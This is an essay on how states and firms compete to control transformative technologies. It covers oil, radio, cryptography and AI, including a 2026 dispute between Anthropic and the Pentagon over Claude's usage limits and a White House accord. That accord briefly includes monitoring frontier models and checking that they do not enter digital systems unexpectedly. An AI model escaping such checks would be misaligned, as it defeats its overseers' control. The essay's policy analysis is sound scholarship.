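# Control of Transformative Technology as a Prize in Rivalry Between States and Firms

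## What makes a technology a prize?

A transformative technology is one that could change the wealth or military power of whole societies, as nuclear fission did and as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may. States and firms have long competed to control such technologies and the materials and companies needed to produce them. A technology becomes a prize when rivals try to control it because they expect the holder to gain power over the others.

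The British navy's switch from coal to oil is an early case. When Winston Churchill became the minister in charge of the navy in 1911, its large warships ran mainly on coal, which Britain mined in abundance. *Naval Innovation* (Dahl, 2001) explains that oil has double the heat content of coal, and that ships burning it need fewer stokers and can refuel at sea. Churchill wanted a division of battleships that could outmanoeuvre the German fleet by making 25 knots, at least four knots faster than existing ships. Only oil would drive them that fast. Britain had no oil, so the switch was a gamble, but he later wrote that "mastery itself was the prize of the venture". In June 1914 he asked the House of Commons for £2.2 million to buy control of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later British Petroleum. A press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, put the vote at 254 to 18. The government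 took 51 per cent of the stock, placed two directors on the board and negotiated a secret contract for 20 years of fuel.

Governments ignore most inventions, including many useful ones, so contests like this one raise the question of when control of a technology becomes a prize, and whether secrecy or shared access leads to safer outcomes once it does.

### A formula for strategic assets

One explicit answer to the question of when comes from two political scientists then at Oxford, Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. They call a good or a technology a strategic asset if it needs attention from the top of the state, because firms and armed services acting alone will handle it badly in competition with other states. They put this as a product:

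Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance means economic or military usefulness. Freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction, so the people making the decision don't take it into account. A company that does foundational research pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it does too little of it. Similarly, a navy has little reason to spend its budget on something that would mostly help the air force.

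Nationalization in this formula is the degree to which the externality helps or hurts one nation and not its rivals, rather than a state taking over a company.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because they consider each one necessary, so a zero on any factor makes the total zero. If they added the factors instead, a machine gun would earn a third of the full score just for being useful. Infantry cannot do without the M240 machine gun, which is their own example, but most countries can build or buy such weapons so easily that heads of government never need to get involved. A new brewing technique fails because national power doesn't depend on brewing, even if the technique takes years to learn and so might keep competitors out. ITER, a 35-nation project to show that fusion power works at large scale, fails on nationalization because the gains will spread across countries, even though any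 competitor would face enormous barriers.

The atomic bomb was surely a prize, but nuclear weapons may score low on the formula because states may already give them all the attention they need, which leaves no neglected externality to correct. The formula measures how much extra attention a technology needs from the state, and this can differ from how badly rivals want it.

### Engines, railways and nitrates

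Externalities come in many kinds. Ding and Dafoe pick out three, which they call strategic logics.

The cumulative logic covers technologies in which early success makes later success easier. Long investment periods, economies of scale and learning by doing create a high barrier to entry for latecomers. Aircraft engines since 1945 are the standard example. Research is expensive, the learning curve is steep, and in 2021 China's defence firms still lagged behind the top producers despite government support. The barrier makes an established firm's position valuable because the firm can charge more than open competition would allow. It also deters private investors from entering without state help. The advantage can fade, however. Once steelmaking became standard practice, the know-how spread and steel lost most of its strategic importance.

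The infrastructure logic covers technologies whose benefits to the economy or the armed forces extend far beyond their suppliers. Between 1850 and 1890, American railways let workers move to where jobs were, gave manufacturers a market large enough for big factories and opened up the wholesale distribution of food. Railway companies could not charge for all these benefits, so left to themselves they would lay too little track.

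Germany's armed forces made the same mistake with radar. They had an early lead over Britain and better sets, but the navy, which had started the work in the early 1930s, shared nothing with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters went up to meet it. Britain had meanwhile tied its own radar into an air defence system with standard reports of each raid's size, course and heading.

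The dependency logic covers goods that a country must keep buying, that have few substitutes, and that come from so few suppliers that an enemy could cut them off. Nitrates were such a good in the First World War. Armies needed them for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrogen, according to *Nitrate* (Bastias Saavedra, 2014). Sutton writes in Chemistry World that stocks in 1914 were far too small even for the short war that people expected. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, a German squadron off Chile interrupted shipments until a British fleet sank it in December 1914. The British blockade also cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate.

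German industry responded by making nitrogen synthetically. Bastias Saavedra reports the view that without this Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. Afterwards the synthetic product displaced the Chilean one on the world market. Germany's dependence was real, but the effort to exploit it helped end it. According to 1914-1918-online, the blockade of raw materials as a whole was only partly successful and hardly explains Germany's defeat.

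The table gives Ding and Dafoe's examples of goods that pass one, two or all three tests. The columns are a simplification, because Ding and Dafoe treat all three factors as matters of degree.

| Logic | Important only | Important, with an externality that rivals share | Important, with an externality that favours one nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
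| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits since 1980 |

### Medical research, oil and AI

Basic medical research is valuable but scores low on the formula. Its importance is high, and so is its externality, since a laboratory that discovers how a disease works cannot charge everyone who later benefits. But doctors in rival countries can use the discovery about as easily as doctors at home, so nationalization is close to zero and the product of the three factors is small. Ding and Dafoe add that governments may still have good reason to pay for such research, since it makes everyone better off even though it doesn't shift the balance between rivals.

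Oil scores high on all three counts. A few giant firms dominated the industry (the cumulative logic), oil improved engines across the economy and the armed forces (the infrastructure logic), and an enemy could cut off the supply. A cut-off can also hurt only one side. Japan depended on the United States for 80 per cent of its oil when Washington imposed its embargo in 1941. A natural disaster that deprived both countries of the same share of their oil would have left the balance between them roughly unchanged.

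Churchill described the externality in a speech of June 1914. According to Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), the record of parliamentary debates, he dismissed the danger of a wartime shortage, arguing that a navy in command of the sea could always get its oil, and that without that command the grain ships would be lost too. He objected instead to the price. Warships designed for oil alone could not go back to coal, so the Admiralty had no alternative to oil, and it was paying more than double what it had paid a few years earlier. Standard Oil dominated one hemisphere and the Shell and Royal Dutch combine the other, and he feared that Anglo-Persian would be the next company to join a "price ring". A supply contract would have delivered the same oil as ownership, but it would also have greatly enriched the company, and he saw no reason for the state to create that value and take no share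 of it.

He was too confident about the war. Dahl writes that in 1917 German submarines sank so many tankers that British ships stayed in harbour as much as they could and destroyers kept to 20 knots. Britain had given up the security of its own coal for speed, a trade-off between the infrastructure and dependency logics. *A Farewell to King Coal* (2018) goes further and attributes the problem of oil-supply security itself to the British, German and American navies, which switched fuels to gain an advantage at sea.

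Ding and Dafoe conclude that all three logics apply to AI and that the infrastructure logic is the most central. They class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that can change most sectors of the economy but takes decades and many further inventions to do so. Private investors cannot capture most of the benefits because they are so broad and slow to arrive. The cumulative logic applies more strongly to some uses than others. A military can hardly keep a long lead in image recognition that builds directly on open civilian research, but a complex weapon system that uses AI may be much harder to copy.

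They think the dependency logic has received disproportionate attention, mostly through American plans to deny China the machines that make advanced chips. US firms held around half of the world market for that equipment. Export controls would use China's dependence as leverage, but they could also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors, which would weaken the American firms in an industry where being large helps a firm grow larger. All this dates from 2021, and the ranking assumes that private investment will fall well short of AI's value to a nation. Someone who rejects that assumption has reason to give the cumulative logic more weight.

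### How Washington misjudged Japan

Ding and Dafoe test the theory at greatest length on the rivalry between the United States and Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s. Japanese firms had taken the lead in several important fields, and American officials, academics and trade associations responded with dozens of lists of "critical technologies". Ding and Dafoe search this record for technologies that the US government wrongly treated as strategic or wrongly ignored.

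Machine tools are their clearest example of an industry wrongly classed as strategic. In 1986 the US government declared the whole industry strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports to America from Japan and other countries. Much of the trade was in mature, standard machines that many countries could make. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who had begun to reduce America's reliance on Japan. A better policy would have singled out items such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports. Trade statistics added to the alarm. The Department of Commerce counted by industry, and its "Office and Computing Machines" category included scales and cash registers. When analysts counted by product, a high-tech deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

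Meanwhile, planners overlooked the military's dependence on a textile fibre. In November 1988 an apparel company called Avtex announced that it was closing, and the armed forces discovered that it was the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. Certifying another source would have taken longer than the remaining supply would last, so officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open. Software received little more attention. The Pentagon's weapon systems used some 400 programming languages and variants, but the Air Force sent nobody when the Office of the Secretary of Defense called contractors together to agree on a standard.

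The US government made some good choices, such as protecting supercomputers more actively than steel. Supercomputers were the industry in which makers learned from each generation of machines how to build the next. But the people who drew up lists of critical technologies mostly asked how useful a technology was, and did not ask whether federal attention would change anything. The National Critical Technologies Panel, which the government set up in 1990 to decide which technologies were critical, published no criteria and left the choice to its 13 members.

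This is a fairly weak test of the theory. Ding and Dafoe chose the episodes with hindsight and judged them by their own standard, and they say that the case illustrates the framework but does not prove it. They also concede that Japan's economic troubles weakened its toolmakers, which removed America's long-term vulnerability regardless of what the US government had put on its lists.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

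The theory has a larger gap, at least for anyone who wants to predict contests. It sets out what governments should treat as strategic, but their actual choices depend on what ministers and their advisers believe about the technology and the other side.

Admiral Fisher, Churchill's adviser and a lifelong enthusiast for oil, received regular reports that Germany was developing oil-fired ships. Dahl thinks these reports gave the final push to Britain's decision to convert its navy to oil. The reports were wrong, and Germany built no surface warships that ran on oil alone until after the First World War. By the Second World War every navy had adopted oil, and Britain's lead, the time by which it was ahead of the next competitor, had disappeared.

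Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes two much more damaging mistakes. In one, leading American experts of the late 1950s believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. They feared that it would gain something close to a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals, and they pressed for a crash programme. The former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg later wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four such missiles, against about forty American ones. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their dissent was sidelined. In Belfield and Ruhl's view, the sprint deterred nothing and hastened the present situation, in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

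The other mistake concerned the atomic bomb itself. Most of the scientists who pressed for the American project did so because they feared a German bomb. But Hitler decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942, after his experts told him that it would take three to four years. Belfield and Ruhl grant that the scientists were right to push ahead on what they knew in 1942, so the error was more one of intelligence than of judgement. The American project still helped to create a new rival. The Soviet Union had not yet started in earnest on a bomb of its own, and the secrets its spies stole from the project let it build one sooner than it otherwise could have.

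The two cases of overestimation show that belief alone can start a contest. A technology becomes a prize if leaders think that it scores high on Ding and Dafoe's three factors and that a rival is close. Its true scores matter later, when the winner learns what the technology is actually worth. The cases do not show how often governments underestimate a rival, and Belfield and Ruhl say plainly that some sprints are justified.

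AI may be especially open to such errors. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that observers of earlier arms races could count battleships, missiles or bombs to see who was ahead. Software offers nothing comparable to count. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI quite easily and so lure others into chasing abilities that may be unachievable. In 2022, Belfield and Ruhl judged American warnings of an "AI gap" with China overblown, because the United States and its partners still dominated the chip supply chain, high-impact research and talent. Observers can measure these inputs to AI, but the measurements do not establish what the resulting systems can do.

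### What a holder can share or withhold

The holder of a technology can share some parts of it and keep control of others. In AI, these parts include compute and model weights. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. It needs compute, which means specialised chips and computing time, to train and run a model. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it.

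- The science consists of general findings, usually in published papers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers papers and data both more essential to research and less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a paper.
- The design is the blueprint, or for AI the source code and the training recipe. A developer can split it. Krakovna suggests publishing the part of the code that defines what a system aims at and keeping back the part that makes it good at getting there, so that the public can check the aim.
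- The working product, for AI, is the set of weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Krakovna's warning about releasing the complete code of a very powerful AI system applies here too: anyone with enough computing power could run it, and others would find it difficult to shut down.
- Use as a service means that customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back while the weights stay where they are. The developer can refuse a customer or withdraw the service, which it cannot do with a file that people have already downloaded.
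- Profits can travel without any knowledge of how the technology works. After 1914 the British government owned most of Anglo-Persian, yet under Treasury rules it appointed two directors and kept out of the company's commercial policy, according to the Business History Conference. Majority ownership gave it a claim on the returns and, if it ever chose to change those rules, the means to take charge.
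- Information about dangers includes accident reports, test results and forecasts. A developer can often warn a rival that a system behaves badly without explaining how to build it. The separation fails where an account of the danger is also an instruction for causing it, as with a flaw that lets an attacker into a computer network.

Krakovna reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that openness about goals and forecasts probably helps in both the short and the long run, while technical openness may eventually intensify a race. She wants the leading companies to agree on guidelines for each kind of information and sees little harm in trying, but notes that it is hard for an outsider to verify what a company is really sharing.

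## How do states take hold of technology that firms build?

Britain secured its oil by buying most of the company that produced it. Governments rarely go that far. More often they depend on technology that private firms own and try to influence the owners with contracts, licences and threats.

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, models how this relationship changes as a technology matures. Her Oxford doctoral thesis deals with general-purpose technologies that are worth a great deal to the economy and also matter to national security. The model has three actors:

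- The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risks. Only the state can change the law.
- Firms want profit, and they are the best at turning research into products.
- Researchers, by which Leung means people at universities and non-profit institutions, want to pursue their research and need someone else to pay for it.

A technology passes through three phases. During emergence, nobody knows whether the research will be profitable, so the state funds most of it. During commercialisation, start-ups appear, private money replaces public money, and armed forces find uses for the products. Other countries also catch up, and people begin to worry about misuse. During contestation, a few firms dominate the market, and a shock, typically an accident or notorious misuse, pushes the state to regulate.

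Over time the state's own laboratories fall behind, so the state needs the firms more. It also becomes more willing to use its power to make law. Leung therefore expects the state to court firms and restrain them at the same time. She predicts four conflicts that grow as the technology matures, and looks for them in the history of three American industries.

| Predicted conflict | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
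|---|---|---|---|
| The state tries to stop firms spreading the technology abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state tries to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| The public attacks firms for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

A struggle over exports occurred in every case, though for different reasons. Congress feared China's rise in space, bioterrorism after the anthrax letters of 2001, and, in the case of cryptography, foreign espionage and hacking. The predictions based on public opinion did badly, and Leung says she has little confidence in that part of the model.

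Aerospace fitted the model worst. Most aerospace firms can't survive without government contracts, so the state stayed powerful long after the point where its power weakens in the model. SpaceX and Blue Origin advertised space tourism but competed for NASA contracts alongside Boeing and Lockheed Martin. People assumed that such companies existed to serve the state, so there was no backlash when they did. The origin of a technology also mattered. Aerospace and cryptography began as defence projects, and the state worried about security from the start. Biotechnology grew out of civilian research, and an early treaty against biological weapons discouraged military interest for decades.

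Leung chose and scored her three cases herself, and all of them come from one country, so they can't establish a general pattern. But her point about customers helps to explain why the American government got what it wanted in radio, which she did not study, and mostly failed in cryptography.

### Radio: how the US Navy kept the alternator at home

The best long-distance radio transmitter of the 1910s was a large rotating machine, the alternator that Ernst Alexanderson had developed at General Electric. Its steady wave was strong enough to carry signals across the Atlantic reliably. During the First World War the US Navy took over the country's commercial radio stations, including one in New Jersey that used a 200-kilowatt alternator. That station belonged to American Marconi, which the British Marconi company controlled.

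Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted to keep radio in government hands after the war, but Congress shelved his bill in early 1919. Meanwhile, Marconi reopened talks with GE about buying some two dozen alternators for roughly $3 million and asked for exclusive rights. British companies already ran much of the world's undersea telegraph network, and American naval officers feared that Britain would dominate long-distance radio as well.

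In late March Owen Young, a vice president of GE, told the Navy about the pending sale. Franklin Roosevelt, then the acting secretary, asked GE to wait until it had talked to naval officers. In April Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper went to New York and urged GE's directors not to sell, relying mainly on persuasion. Bullard reportedly invoked the wishes of President Wilson, though it is unclear how far Wilson was involved.

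GE objected that it had no other customer of Marconi's size. The officers proposed that GE help set up an American company that would run international radio and buy the machines. Daniels still preferred public ownership and would not approve a formal contract without Congress, so GE went ahead without one and negotiated to buy out the British interest in American Marconi. American Marconi was in a poor position to refuse because the Navy still held its large stations and a foreign-controlled company could expect little help from Washington.

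GE founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919, and RCA took over American Marconi's business the next month. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock and reserved its directorships for American citizens. A government representative could attend board meetings, and Wilson gave that job to Bullard.

RCA also helped settle a dispute over patents. GE, the telephone company AT&T and the electrical firm Westinghouse each owned patents that the others needed to make good radio equipment. In wartime the Navy had let its suppliers ignore this problem by accepting the legal liability. The companies agreed to share their patents in a series of deals in 1920 and 1921.

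The Navy thus got American control without owning the company, but it had also helped to create a private monopoly. The Justice Department sued in 1930, and in 1932 GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA. Vacuum tubes and short-wave transmission had already replaced the alternator during the 1920s.

The state succeeded here because it had something to offer at each step. GE built the machines in its own factory and wanted a buyer, and Marconi needed American permission to operate in the United States. In the case of cryptography, the government had far less to bargain with.

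### Cryptography: how the US government lost its hold

The National Security Agency (NSA) listens to foreign communications and protects American ones. Strong encryption helps it protect American messages but makes foreign ones harder to read. Until the 1970s the agency had little competition, since few people outside government did serious work on codes.

Banks and other businesses then began to need encryption for their computers. IBM designed a cipher, the NSA advised on changes, and in 1977 the government adopted the result as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its 56-bit key had 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford argued that a rich intelligence agency could afford a machine that tried them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2^72 times as long to find, too long for any such machine.

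In 1976 Diffie and Hellman also published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear, which was a greater threat to the NSA's position. The next year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing such work might violate the arms export rules, but the researchers presented it anyway.

In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. A secrecy order forbids an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application, even if the government had no part in the work. Both orders provoked protests, and officials lifted them within months. The NSA then settled for a voluntary scheme under which academics could send it their papers before publication.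 According to Leung, the agency also privately pressed researchers to retract papers and sought restrictions on grants for cryptography.

Firms were harder to restrain once they began to sell encryption in ordinary software. The government still classed strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits, but in 1995 a French student used borrowed computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. Foreign customers had no reason to accept such weak encryption. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already written a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, which spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges.

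In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would encrypt telephone calls with a strong cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip would have its own key, split between two government agencies. With every call, the chip would also send that call's key in scrambled form. Police with legal authority could collect the two halves of the chip's key, unscramble the call's key and listen in.

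Use of the chip was voluntary. The administration hoped to make it standard by buying Clipper telephones itself and by letting firms export them more freely. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys, and companies doubted that anyone overseas would buy such a product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a technical flaw. The chip checked the extra block with a code only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then make encrypted calls that the police could not unscramble.

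The administration tried softer versions of the same idea for several years while its position weakened. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the arms export rules to the Commerce Department's lighter ones. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a federal court that source code was a form of speech. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a DES key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review.

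The government's control over cryptography weakened because the crucial knowledge was mathematics that anyone could read, and foreigners could write the software themselves. An export ban therefore cost American firms sales without keeping the product from anyone determined to have it. Government orders made up only a small part of the industry's revenue, so the NSA could not use them to influence firms as the Navy had influenced GE. Internet commerce also needed secure payments, which gave the government an economic reason to back down. Leung finds that cryptography was the only case in which economic growth became a more important goal for the state as the technology matured.

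Leung notes that Apple and Google publicly refused to cooperate with the NSA, but less visible service providers still gave it user data.

### Tools from mild to strong

In these episodes, states used several of their tools for steering firms. The table lists seven such tools, roughly in order of strength.

| Tool | How it works | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The state sets terms as a customer | NASA and the Pentagon leased capacity on commercial satellites |
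| Subsidy | It pays a firm to do something it would otherwise do less of | The US Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for chip factories in 2024 |
| Equity | It becomes a part-owner | The US government took about 10 per cent of Intel in 2025 |
| Export licence | It decides which foreigners may buy | From 1999 American satellite makers needed licences under the arms rules |
| Secrecy order | It forbids an inventor to disclose the invention | The US government silenced Davida for a few months in 1978 |
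| Compulsion | It orders a firm to act | In 2023 President Biden used a Korean War law to make AI developers report safety tests; President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Ownership | It takes over the business | The British Post Office absorbed the country's private telegraph companies in 1870 |

The United States also made atomic energy a state monopoly in 1946. The ranking is approximate, since a small stake may give the state a board seat or no influence. Procurement can be coercive even though a firm can decline a contract, because a large customer can punish a supplier for declining.

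### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts. But its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

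Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

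Trump and Hegseth responded the next day. They ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department then ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days.

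The government softened its position somewhat once it had to defend it in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

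Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August the California court set one aside. The National Law Review explains that the law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith does not fit that description. The court also called the government's record "slim". Judge Rita Lin wrote that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them.

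On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

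The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but this ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The company said it was considering further review. The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, since frontier developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. But the Pentagon won only the right to stop buying Claude. It did not obtain a version without the restrictions, and it had no way to demand one under procurement law.

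### Government shares in technology companies

Trump's second administration has also bought into companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with subsidies that Intel had not yet received. A month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them. Officials also talked publicly about stakes in defence contractors, and quantum computing firms discussed similar deals.

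None of these companies is a frontier developer, although Intel makes chips. The shares also don't necessarily give the government control. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But when the Japanese firm Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the government took a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel. The share has almost no financial value, but it lets the president veto moving the headquarters and some plant closures. A government that wants influence over an AI developer would gain more from such a veto than from a large passive holding.

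### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has mostly relied on promises from the frontier developers themselves. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Amodei joined executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do, create an independent committee to supervise those teams, and work with independent external auditors, according to iDNES.cz (2026). Trump called the deal morally binding, but it appears to have no legal force. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some industry leaders have asked for it.

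On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other three members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon undersecretary and the head of the federal personnel office. The announcement did not give the group power to enforce the Accord.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models. The Force has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulation. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it also told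 developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the Force met the companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates for several measures. By the end of 2026, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor. Each will also announce a process for checking that its models don't enter digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

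These promises are more specific than the original pledge, and outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the company chooses and pays that auditor, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies may comply anyway for fear of losing the government's favour, since it has just punished one of the signatories. That would give Washington influence over them, though whoever is in office would mostly decide how to use it.

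### How Beijing directs Chinese developers

Chinese developers are mostly private too, and Beijing uses several of the same tools. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and promised public money for it. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. A developer therefore has to satisfy officials before launching such a service, which American law does not require. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values".

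The state also takes small stakes that come with unusual rights. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Beijing can also use export law to restrict which technology leaves the country. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China restricted the export of recommendation algorithms, so ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to hand over TikTok's most valuable component.

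A Chinese firm has little prospect of defeating its defence ministry in court, as Anthropic defeated the US defence department in California. But the Chinese government's ability to direct AI development still has limits. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research, and was not among the companies Beijing picked as national AI champions in 2017 and 2018.

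### Leung's forecasts seven years on

In a thesis finished in July 2019, Leung predicted that some AI firms would willingly sell to the military, that researchers would lose influence, that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms and that the state would turn to export controls. Many observers had concluded that Silicon Valley would refuse defence work after Google's dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video. It was then the best-known dispute between an American AI company and the military. More than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against the project in 2018, and Google let the contract lapse.

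Leung's forecast about sales has held up well. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google had dropped its public pledge not to build AI weapons a few months earlier. But Leung expected firms to divide into those that cooperate and those that don't, and Anthropic did both, serving the military on classified networks while refusing to allow two uses of its technology.

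She was right about export controls as well, although the most important ones apply to chips. She had warned that controls on software would work poorly, as they had in cryptography. Her forecast about legislation looks least accurate, at least for US federal law. The White House chose a voluntary accord, and the Pentagon acted against Anthropic under existing procurement laws.

The claim about researchers is harder to judge. Google's return to defence work suggests that its staff lost influence. Leung counts Google's employees as researchers when she discusses AI, but she defines researchers as people outside firms, so by her definition the Maven protest was a dispute within a firm.

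The Anthropic dispute also shows a gap in Leung's model. She treats the state's need for commercial technology as drawing it and firms together, and explains a firm's reluctance to arm the state by its fear of public anger. In 2026 that need caused the conflict, because Anthropic had built limits into Claude that mattered more as the Pentagon came to rely on it.

### Should the state own the frontier developers?

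Some people think a government will, or should, simply take over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would be running some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028.

Supporters of nationalisation ask why an unelected chief executive should decide which military uses of such a powerful technology are acceptable. If the public dislikes mass surveillance, they say, Congress can ban it. The best reply also comes from the Anthropic dispute, where the company's refusal made the Pentagon's demands public and brought the matter before two courts. A state laboratory could not have sued its own government. Supporters can rightly answer that contract terms are a poor substitute for law, but a ban protects no one until Congress passes it.

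A second argument for state ownership is that intelligence agencies know more than companies about protecting model weights from theft by foreign spies. But state ownership does not guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies penetrated the state-run Manhattan Project. The government could also vet staff and set security standards while the company stays private, as it does with defence contractors.

Supporters add that a single national project would end the race between domestic companies and could slow down for safety. But it would still face foreign rivals, who might see a state takeover as preparation for war.

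Opponents of state ownership usually argue first that the state lacks the competence to develop the technology. Leung's cases support them, since the state's ability to innovate faded as its technologies matured. Highly paid engineers might also leave. Supporters usually reply that the state can own a laboratory without managing it. The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for the US government for over sixty years. But Los Alamos had no private competitors building nuclear weapons that its scientists could leave to join.

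The law is another obstacle. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation, which would be enormous for the leading AI companies. Neither problem is decisive if Congress supports the takeover, and in a crisis it might.

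The objection based on AI's civilian uses is harder to answer. Ding and Dafoe expect most of AI's value to come from its spread through the economy. A nationalised developer would have to serve hospitals, shops and foreign customers, some of whom would stop trusting it. The state could instead take over only the most dangerous models and leave the rest to the market, but it would need a reliable way to identify them before developers finish building them.

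## How much power does the winner get?

People who want a government to own the leading AI developers usually assume that whoever controls the best AI will have great power over everyone else. Nobody has won the AI race yet, but the United States won the race for the atomic bomb and was the only country that had one from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949.

### What the atomic monopoly achieved

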